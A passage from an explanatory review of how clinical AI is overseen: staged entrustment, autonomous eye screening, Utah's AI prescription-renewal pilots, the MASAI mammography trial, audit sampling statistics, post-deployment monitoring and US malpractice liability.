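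*SCALES-AI* requires a new rating not only after an update but also when someone changes the prompt or the documents that the tool draws on, when guidelines change, or when performance drifts. For example, if cardiologists lower the target for blood pressure, unchanged software will keep renewing prescriptions that it should now refer.

### Where software differs from a trainee

The lower levels still depend on human review, which the scheme was supposed to relieve. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot both care for patients and reliably find the errors that complex AI systems make. If they are right, patients at level 2 have only partial protection, and the evidence collected there is also poor.

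Suppose the prescription software errs in 3% of its drafts. At first, pharmacists catch 40% of the errors and wrongly override 5% of the correct drafts, so they override about 6% of all drafts. A year later they have grown used to the software. They catch only 20% of the errors and wrongly override 1% of the correct drafts, so they override about 1.6% of all drafts. A committee that judged the software by overrides would conclude that errors had fallen by almost three-quarters and entrust it with more, although the software is no better and the supervision has got worse. The fall from 30% to 12% in how often radiologists rejected lung clots flagged by an AI could likewise have been read as an improvement in the AI.

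The answer is to gather evidence from people who have not seen the AI's output. At level 1, clinicians decide without seeing the AI's answer, so they cannot defer to it. At level 2, assessors can re-examine a random sample of cases without seeing either the AI's draft or the pharmacist's decision. This takes skilled people and time, but only for a limited period and number of cases, whereas a permanent human reviewer has to stay alert for years. The assessors would still miss any errors they share with the AI.

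Supervising an AI also achieves less than supervising a junior doctor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) distinguishes oversight of clinical quality from the supervision of doctors in training, which helps them become independent. Correcting a junior doctor improves the care that doctor gives later in their career. As Patil and colleagues note, an AI does not learn from a supervisor's correction. The developer may use the correction in the next version, but the hospital then has to test it.

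Unlike a trainee, an AI also has no career or conscience at stake. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (2024) describes entrustment as reciprocal, because the supervisor and the trainee depend on each other for the patient's care and the trainee's learning. A junior doctor who feels out of their depth has reasons to ring a senior colleague, including fear for the patient and for their own licence. Software alerts a senior colleague only if its developers have built it to recognise such a situation.

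The law can give someone other than the AI a stake in preventing errors. Bressman and colleagues propose that the supervising clinician and the institution be liable for high-risk functions and for AI with a restricted licence, and that developers become liable as the AI gains autonomy. A developer that loses revenue when a board suspends its product has a strong reason to prevent errors. This is a fair substitute for having a career at risk, and arguably better than today's arrangement, in which the clinician who signs may take most of the blame. It doesn't replace conscience, because it influences people who work on the AI months before the patient is treated and who will never see that patient. The practical answer is to test whether the AI behaves as a conscientious clinician would, as the planted danger signs do at level 3.

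Skill may also carry over less well from one task to another in AI than in humans. Seven EPAs are enough to cover the core of vascular neurosurgery because supervisors assume that a surgeon who can clip one simple aneurysm can clip most others. That assumption is unsafe for AI. The pneumonia algorithm that had learned features of its home hospital failed at the same task elsewhere. Entrusting AI task by task handles this better than a general licence based on examinations, but the tasks have to be narrower than a human's, and a hospital will need many more of them. Some retesting would be quick. The prescription software probably needs a full trial before it renews insulin, but only a short one before it renews a third blood-pressure drug.

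The most important difference for safety may be scale. An update might stop the software from detecting raised potassium, which 1% of patients have. At level 4, with a weekly check, software that renewed 4,000 prescriptions a week would then issue about 40 unsafe renewals before anyone looked. A junior doctor who missed the same problem but renewed 50 prescriptions a week would issue about one unsafe renewal every two weeks, and the doctor in the next clinic would probably not make the same mistake. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that failures of AI that acts by itself are faster and harder to trace than those of a clinician who misreads advice, and more likely to spread before anyone notices.

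Identical errors are easier to look for. Once a pharmacist finds one unsafe renewal, the clinics can search their records for the other 39 and correct the software everywhere at once, which they couldn't do with the habits of 80 doctors. The trainee scale doesn't limit volume because a person can only do so much in a working day, so a version for AI should add a limit. If the clinics had allowed only 400 renewals in the first week after the update, about four would have been unsafe.

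Scarcity makes it harder to supervise both trainees and AI. The clinic in Bergman's example needs autonomous AI because it has few doctors, but that also leaves it few people to review cases during the supervised period. The accredited centres in Bressman's scheme could do the reviewing, but their patients may differ from the clinic's, and Bergman calls local validation non-negotiable. *From Agents to Governance*, a framework for clinicians' AI skills, concedes that the steering committees it recommends may be feasible only in well-resourced academic hospitals.

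Hospitals can also skip stages without deciding to. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, some tools that manage clinicians' inboxes draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. So a change of settings can move an AI from level 2 to level 3 or 4 without committee approval or supporting evidence.

No published trial seems to have tested staged entrustment of clinical AI. The idea rests on viewpoints, frameworks and policy proposals, and the long use of EPAs for trainees is weak evidence that they would work for software, which differs from trainees in many ways. A trial could randomly assign clinics to staged entrustment or to permanent approval of every output, using the same AI, and compare harm to patients and hours of staff time. It would also have to check whether separate committees, given the same record, place the AI at the same level. Most importantly,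 it would have to run through at least one software update, because an update could make the AI's earlier record less relevant, a problem that doesn't arise with trainees.

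## Trials and pilots of AI that works without case-by-case review

Staged entrustment begins with a clinician checking everything the AI does, whereas Price's longer-term proposal would test the AI without that clinician. According to The Regulatory Review, Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work where there is little medical expertise. Experts would check random samples of a product's results once it is on sale. For now, Price would give clinicians who stay in the loop a clear and limited job, with training and support.

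Price's proposal changes who must take part in a trial. Suppose a company makes software that interprets heart ultrasound and expects nurses in rural clinics to use it. If cardiologists take the images and overrule bad readings during the trial, the results will be better than the clinics can expect. Under the proposal, nurses would take the images, nobody would correct the software, and an image too blurred to read would count as a failure. Some software that helps specialists would fail such a trial, but a regulator could still approve it for use by specialists only.

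Developers and hospitals have cut back case-by-case review in three main ways. They let the AI complete a narrow task alone, divide the work between AI and clinicians, or have the AI refer low-confidence cases to a person.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and treatment works best before the patient notices any loss of sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

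In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system much as Price would later recommend. They enrolled 900 patients at ten US primary care sites, where staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures. For comparison, a specialist centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

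The software therefore missed about one affected patient in eight. That is easier to accept in screening than in an emergency, because retinopathy usually worsens slowly and the patient is due back in a year. Many patients would also have had no examination without it. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been examined, compared with 22% of the referral group. But only 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result then saw a specialist.

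Other systems have had more trouble in ordinary clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede and colleagues, 2020) studied Google's retinopathy software in Thailand. The software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Rejecting these images was safe, but some patients then had to travel to a specialist they may not have needed. Lee and colleagues (2021) tested seven screening algorithms on images from almost 24,000 US veterans and found that sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. One product's success is therefore poor evidence that another will work, even on the same narrow task.

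### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which generative AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the pilot's rules. Although it is titled a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025.

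A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, a US electronic prescribing network. If the dose or schedule has changed, it refers the case to a doctor.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had.
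4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must still see a clinician at intervals. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor's review at any time, but if the software can't read the label or match it to the patient, it offers only a technical support address, which is little use to someone running out of tablets.

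These limits restrict what the AI can do, but its list of about 190 drugs is broad. It includes antacids and vitamins as well as blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, so the consequences of a wrong renewal depend on the drug.

Under the signed agreement, human checks decrease in three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard.

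Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had not yet tested the AI without prior review. The results from its first five months show how often doctors agreed with the AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

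For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals, and the first doctor hesitated over about 65 of them. A second doctor reviewed those 65, and at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had hesitated over, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Both doctors also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask about a symptom.

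The doctors work with Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate too. Utah has started an independent review. The sample was also small, probably no more than 250 patients. Even if none of 250 patients was harmed, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and doctors as minor to moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

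### What doctors object to in the Utah pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April asking it to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned of only after the launch. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, since people may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. The state refused to suspend the pilot, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal. This answers the concern about the first phase, but not about the later ones.

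The disagreement depends partly on what one compares the AI with. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects may be more careful than current practice, even if it falls short of the reassessment the board describes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes a similar approach to whether the AI should need access to the patient's health record, weighing the advantages of access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. A trial could settle the question by comparing the AI's renewals with ordinary ones.

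Missing physical measurements are harder to make up for with better questions. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, but the AI cannot. Patients could report a home reading, but those who haven't taken one may be the ones who most need a check.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the health policy scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would reduce needless referrals, but the system could also approve some renewals that a doctor should see. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

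Utah has approved other pilots, including one by Legion Health with stricter promotion rules. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement with Utah sets no such pass mark, and Doctronic's 91% would fail Legion's. But a pass mark is useful only if the reviewers are careful.

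Nolla Health's pilot goes beyond renewals. Since the autumn of 2026, its AI has been able to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so the AI has more to get wrong than with a renewal, but a poor choice of acne cream is usually less dangerous than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. Law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether the software needs FDA authorisation.

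### Dividing mammograms between one reader and two

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need both. Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI did not test AI working alone.

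The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and an earlier report by Hernström and colleagues (2025) gives the reading workload:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
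|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening is due, are the best test of whether screening missed something that mattered. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, using a margin of 20%, but it did not show that AI prevented interval cancers. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

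Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis. The trial also doesn't show whether radiologists found more cancers because of the marks on the scans or because the risk scores led them to look harder at some scans.

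MASAI is useful evidence on human review because it measured how the AI and radiologists performed together. A radiologist who saw a low score may have looked less carefully, but any cancers missed as a result are included in the 82. The main uncertainty is whether the results would hold elsewhere, since the trial used one AI system in one country with mostly experienced radiologists.

### Separate roles for the AI and the radiologist

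*Beyond Assistance* (2025), by Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol, proposes that AI and radiologists divide the work instead of doing the same task at the same time, since radiologists tend to give the AI's advice too little or too much weight. Under the paper's three arrangements, the AI prepares the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, drafts the report afterward, or handles different cases from the radiologist. Rajpurkar's team also found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average accuracy.

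Only the last of these, dividing cases between the AI and the radiologist, lets the AI interpret a scan alone. Clinicians never see the cases given to the AI, so they cannot replace its correct answers with wrong ones, but they also cannot correct its mistakes. Dividing cases therefore works best if the AI gets those in which it is more accurate than the radiologist, which may not be the ones that look simple.

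The other two arrangements still depend on someone checking the AI. If the AI leaves a previous cancer out of the history, much as the AI summaries tested in San Diego left out important facts, the radiologist may interpret the scan without knowing about it.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A hospital can also let the AI's confidence decide who handles a case. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, describe how this could work for MRI scans of the prostate. Theirs is a legal analysis of an example system and contains no performance data. The process has four steps:

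1. The software receives the scan and relevant clinical information about the patient.
2. It estimates how likely the patient is to have a cancer that needs attention.
3. If the software is confident that there is no such cancer, its result becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan.
4. A radiologist reads all other scans, including those that look cancerous and those the software is less sure are clear.

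The AI can therefore clear a patient alone, but it cannot diagnose cancer alone. The hospital has to choose how confident is confident enough. An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose 250 of 1,000 men have a significant cancer, and the software's estimates are accurate on average:

| AI clears scans with an estimated risk below | Scans no radiologist reads | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
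| 2% | 125 | 1 |
| 5% | 300 | 6 |
| 10% | 450 | 18 |

Raising the threshold from 2% to 5% saves 175 readings but misses five more cancers. Radiologists would also miss some of those five, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many they would catch. Shojaei and colleagues cite a study in which AI reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%, the same share as in the first row.

The threshold catches only errors that the AI is unsure about. If a tumour looks unlike those in the training data, the software may estimate a risk of 0.5% and clear the patient. Lowering the threshold to 1% would not catch this error. Such confident errors can be common. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, the published accuracy figures imply that people reviewed about 15% of the cases, and that these contained only about half of the AI's errors. Nobody reviewed the other half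 because the AI was confident in its answers.

Finding errors that the AI makes with confidence requires information from outside the AI. Shojaei and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, and that urologists and pathologists report cancers that turn up later. The researchers also suggest letting staff send a cleared patient's scan to a radiologist if new symptoms or test results raise suspicion. They note that the EU's duty of human oversight could mean checking each output or making sure the whole system works properly. They favour matching oversight to the system's autonomy, because expert review of every case would defeat the purpose of the software.

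### The conditions for leaving out the reviewer

All these designs need a task narrow enough to test, an outcome that reveals mistakes, and a safe course of action when the AI cannot decide. The systems meet these conditions to different degrees:

| System | What the AI settles | What would reveal a mistake | When the AI cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Whether the patient needs a specialist | A later eye examination | The patient is referred to a specialist |
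| Utah renewals | Whether to repeat a prescription, once prior review ends | A sampled review, or harm that someone reports | A doctor decides |
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read the scan | Cancer before the next screening | A radiologist reads every scan anyway |
| Prostate MRI | Whether a scan is clear | A later diagnosis of cancer | A radiologist reads the scan |

The Utah pilot is weakest at tracking patient outcomes. Doctronic has to report health problems caused by a renewal only if it becomes aware of them, and it may not learn that a patient had a stroke if the hospital doesn't know the company was involved. Most of the pilot's benchmarks measure agreement with doctors, completed renewals, speed and satisfaction. Clinical outcomes are left to an annual review in the last phase, although the pilot lasts 12 months unless the state extends it.

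When dangerous mistakes are rare, checking random samples can easily miss them, so outcomes need to be tracked as well. If the software renewed 5,000 prescriptions a month and five were dangerous, a 5% random sample would have a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10% sample would have a 41% chance. Sampling is better at detecting common faults. Reviewers could also focus their samples on the drugs that do the most harm when a renewal is wrong.

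### Unusual patients and changing performance

Patients who differ from those in the trial are a problem for every design. The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR excludes pregnant patients and those with any of several existing eye conditions. The software also looks only for diabetic retinopathy, while a specialist examining the same eye might notice glaucoma. Exclusions work if staff can recognise who is excluded, which is easy for pregnancy but hard for an undiagnosed rare disease. Developers may also have tested their AI on too few patients from some groups. According to The Regulatory Review, the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

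Performance can also drift after a successful trial, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or a vendor changes a threshold in an update. If missed cancers increase with a particular scanner setting, Shojaei and colleagues recommend that the hospital send scans taken with that setting to radiologists until the manufacturer fixes the problem.

An increase in missed cancers is hard to detect. Suppose a hospital clears 1,250 prostate scans a year by AI, and radiologists reread 5% of them, or about 62. If a new scanner raised the share of cleared patients with cancer from 0.8% to 4%, missed cancers would rise from 10 to 50 a year. Even if radiologists recognised every cancer in the sample, their chance of finding at least one would be 39% before the change and 92% after it. A single missed cancer would therefore be weak evidence that the miss rate had risen. The hospital would need a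 larger sample in the months after any change, or records of later diagnoses.

### Why open-ended advice is harder to test

Screening software answers the same question for every patient, so a trial can measure how often it is right. An LLM that advises patients may face any symptom, and there may be several reasonable answers or none. Doctronic's agreement with Utah cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Matching a clinician's judgment is weaker evidence than matching the result of a later examination or a later cancer diagnosis, because the AI and the clinician can both be wrong.

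Referral is less reliable for such systems too. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, cite research in which high-performing LLMs often overstated their confidence and failed to refer uncertain cases to clinicians. They also cite an analysis of AI agent evaluations, in which 83% measured technical correctness but only 5% looked at behaviour over time. They interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in late 2025 and found that healthcare agents still worked under near-total human oversight. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, similarly conclude that no medical agent yet manages a whole clinical process by itself, from checking the image to arranging follow-up.

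Developers can make an LLM's task easier to test by limiting what it may do. Doctronic's AI can discuss a patient's health at length but can only renew a prescription or refer the case, and Nolla's can choose only from treatments approved in advance. These limits rule out an invented drug or a tenfold dose. They do not protect a patient who describes chest pain as indigestion if the AI fails to question them further, because it is still allowed to renew their usual tablets.

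## Audits, surveys and legal analysis: oversight by institutions

Somebody has to notice if clinical AI gets worse, whether it works alone or under review, and a single clinician is badly placed to do so. Suppose X-ray software errs in 2% of images, and a radiologist who reviews 250 images a week catches 40% of the errors, or about two a week. If a new scanner doubles the error rate, the radiologist will catch about four. But even at the original rate, the radiologist would catch four or more in about one week in seven by chance, and so has little reason to suspect the software.

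At a hospital with 20 such radiologists, the number of errors caught each week would rise from about 40 to about 80, and an increase that large would almost never happen by chance. The hospital would still have to confirm that these were errors, because radiologists also override correct answers.

Some faults do not show up in any single case. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses an algorithm that estimated patients' risk from what their care cost, and that put Black patients at a disadvantage. A clinician who sees one patient's score cannot tell whether an equally ill patient of another race would have scored higher, but someone who compares thousands of records can.

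Each hospital needs its own figures, because a developer's average across many hospitals can hide a local fault. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% at one of 50 equally busy hospitals, the overall rate rises only to 2.04%.

Testing before sale does not remove that need. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the AI devices cleared by the FDA up to December 2025 had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Performance can also fall after deployment. The systematic review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports a drop in AUC from 0.95 to 0.70. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

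### How much a clean audit proves

In an audit, experts check a random sample of the AI's outputs. If the AI errs in a share p of all outputs, the chance that a sample of n contains no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3 / n. If 300 sampled outputs contain no error, the true rate is probably below about 1%. One error among the 300 raises that limit to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. For a limit of 0.1%, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no error.

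The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error, which reviewers in the experiments rarely did. It also applies only to patients as a whole. If 4% of patients are pregnant, a sample of 300 will include only about 12 of them.

| What the auditors checked without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 outputs, if they catch every error | 1% |
| 300 outputs, if they catch 40% of errors | 2.5% |
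| 300 outputs, if they catch 16% of errors | 6% |
| The 12 outputs for pregnant patients, if they catch every error | 22% |

If the software gets 10% of the pregnant patients' cases wrong and makes no other errors, a random sample of 300 outputs has a 30% chance of containing no errors. The hospital could separately audit 300 outputs for pregnant patients, but a small clinic might need years to collect that many.

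A larger sample can make up for auditors who miss errors at random. Auditors who catch 40% of errors would have to check 750 outputs to reach the 1% limit. But a larger sample doesn't help if auditors never recognise a certain kind of error, such as a fact missing from both the AI's summary and the patient's records. To find those errors, the hospital needs other information, such as later diagnoses or patients' complaints.

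### Which cases to audit

The evidence available to a hospital depends on how it uses the AI. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains that when AI runs silently in the background, staff can compare its outputs with what happened to the patients. Once clinicians review the outputs, the evidence comes largely from their edits, overrides and ratings, which reflect their vigilance as well as the AI's accuracy.

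For AI-written notes, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write a brief version of about one note in 20 before they read the AI's draft. Because the clinician's version is written independently, comparing the two can reveal what the software routinely leaves out. If each clinician has 20 consultations a day and so writes one extra note daily, a sample of 300 would take one clinician 300 working days, or a department of 30 clinicians ten working days. The clinician may forget the same detail that the AI omitted, so a recording would be a better standard, but checking recordings takes longer.

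Amoei and colleagues propose that reviewers concentrate on suspicious cases instead of a fixed share of cases. Warning signs include citations that do not support the answer, different answers when the model runs again, and patients who are very ill or have unusual symptoms. They would also treat disagreement between the clinician and the AI as a safety signal.

Reviewing only suspicious cases, such as those where the clinician and the AI disagree, should find more errors per hour of work, but it would miss errors in cases where they agree. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a study of software that classifies bowel polyps during an examination. Experienced endoscopists were right 75.2% of the time and the software 71.6%. When they agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time, so more than a fifth of their shared answers were wrong. Reviewers who looked only at disagreements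 would have seen none of those errors. They also couldn't estimate the overall error rate, because suspicious cases are not typical. A hospital that targets its reviews therefore also needs to review a random sample of cases.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations held between therapy sessions, rejects both reviewing every message and making occasional, unplanned checks. Reviewing every message would exhaust the clinicians. Even at one minute per conversation, reading all 350,000 would take about 5,800 hours, roughly three years of full-time work. Unplanned checks are likely to miss important failures.

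The same paper treats growing agreement between human reviewers and an automated evaluator as a sign that oversight is improving. But agreement could also grow because the reviewers have started to defer to the evaluator. To rule this out, reviewers should give their ratings before they see the automated ones.

### Whether hospitals keep checking

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil does not name the review, so it is hard to check how the researchers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

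Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live, but it may continue without being reported. Researchers may publish before a hospital has used a tool for long, and the staff who monitor it later may never publish. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how projects involve clinical staff, found that reporting was inconsistent and often selective, which frequently obscured how long the involvement lasted. With only 12 studies, up to 22% of deployments could plausibly have such a mechanism, even if the studies were a random sample and their reports were complete.

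More direct evidence suggests that monitoring is often missing. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess their AI's accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a checklist to two AI deployments in England's National Health Service, which are too few to generalise from. When the tools went live, data governance and procurement were more complete than local validation, staff preparation, monitoring and rules for stopping the software.

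Hospitals that want to monitor their AI also have little research to guide them. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous.

Some systems have monitoring built in. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that runs each new model silently before clinicians see its results. It records every input and output, the model version and what the clinician did. Clinicians can mark a result as right or wrong, correct it and report a poor image. The record of inputs is especially useful because staff can notice changes in the images before anyone knows whether the diagnoses were correct.

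A second example is an LLM that searches and summarises patient records. Staff could write their own tasks for it, and *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) counts 752 tasks that staff ran 15,322 times. Only two had completed central review for organisation-wide use. Restricting who could write tasks had led staff to develop them in personal documents, outside the organisation's oversight. The paper therefore recommends letting staff write tasks freely, logging everything and reviewing more widely used tasks more thoroughly.

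That seems sensible for a search tool, because a forbidden prompt in a private document is harder to monitor than a permitted one in a log. But how often staff use a task doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. A rarely used task that extracts chemotherapy doses may need more scrutiny than a popular one that lists past appointments.

### What to do with the errors

Finding errors protects patients only if someone acts on them. Hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality meetings, where clinicians discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes similar reviews for AI, led by a group that is independent of the developer and vendor. Each review would classify the failure and end with a corrective action, a person responsible for it and a follow-up plan. If the hospital had introduced the software without evaluating it or training staff,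 the reviewers would treat that as a failure too, instead of considering only the clinician who missed the error.

Reviewers need to know what the clinician saw. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the software's version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation if the output materially affected care. Without this record, reviewers may not be able to tell after an update whether the clinician ignored good advice or followed bad advice. The hospital should also have a plan for returning to an earlier version or turning the software off.

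A hospital may avoid auditing its errors for fear that the record would help a patient who sues. US law protects some patient-safety discussions from use in court, and *AI Morbidity and Mortality* suggests holding reviews under that protection so that staff can speak openly. However, this secrecy could leave the patient uninformed. Agyei's proposed framework includes telling patients about incidents and giving them a way to seek redress, which a hospital can do without publishing what staff said in the review.

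### Who answers for a mistake in the United States

In an example from Toro-Tobon and colleagues, an AI flags a thyroid lump that the doctor considers harmless. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy with complications, while overriding it may delay a cancer diagnosis, and the doctor can be blamed in either case.

Fear of liability gives doctors more reason to accept an AI's flags than to override them, even when most of the flags they dispute are false alarms. Suppose 95 of 100 disputed flags are false. Overriding all 100 spares 95 people a biopsy but delays five cancer diagnoses. Those five patients have a reason to sue, while the other 95 may never learn what they avoided. Accepting all 100 leads to 95 needless biopsies, most of which will end in relief and no complaint.

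Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that human review makes doctors the final guarantors of systems whose workings they cannot see. They also point out that the earlier checks vary. Regulators treat diagnostic software in radiology as a medical device, but hospitals often develop risk scores without regulation, and the generative AI used in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated. Doctors may therefore have to compensate for missing checks.

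US malpractice law differs between states, but liability generally depends on whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have and, if not, whether that failure injured the patient. Neither following the AI nor overriding it settles by itself whether the clinician was negligent. Doctors could be liable for missing a cancer before AI existed, but the software adds a record that they were warned.

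A jury sees that record after the cancer has been found, and may give the warning more weight than it deserved at the time. Knowing how often such flags are wrong would help the jury. A hospital that audits its software can provide that figure, so good monitoring could also protect clinicians who override the AI for good reasons.

Hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of their employees. But many US doctors are not employees of the hospital where they work, which makes it harder to hold the hospital responsible for their decisions. In many states, a hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, for instance if it chose or maintained the software carelessly.

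A patient may also sue the developer over a defective product or an inadequate warning, but this is often harder. Courts have not always treated software as a product, and federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding approval process. The developer can also argue that it warned the doctor, whose job was to check the output. A requirement for human review strengthens that argument whether or not the review works.

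Compensation in court is one kind of accountability, which Agyei distinguishes from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. In the thyroid case, a court might compensate the patient, a medical board might discipline the doctor, the hospital might withdraw the software, and the FDA might require the manufacturer to correct it. Agyei's "accountability vacuum" is a failure to assign these duties clearly or carry them out, which can happen even where the law is clear.

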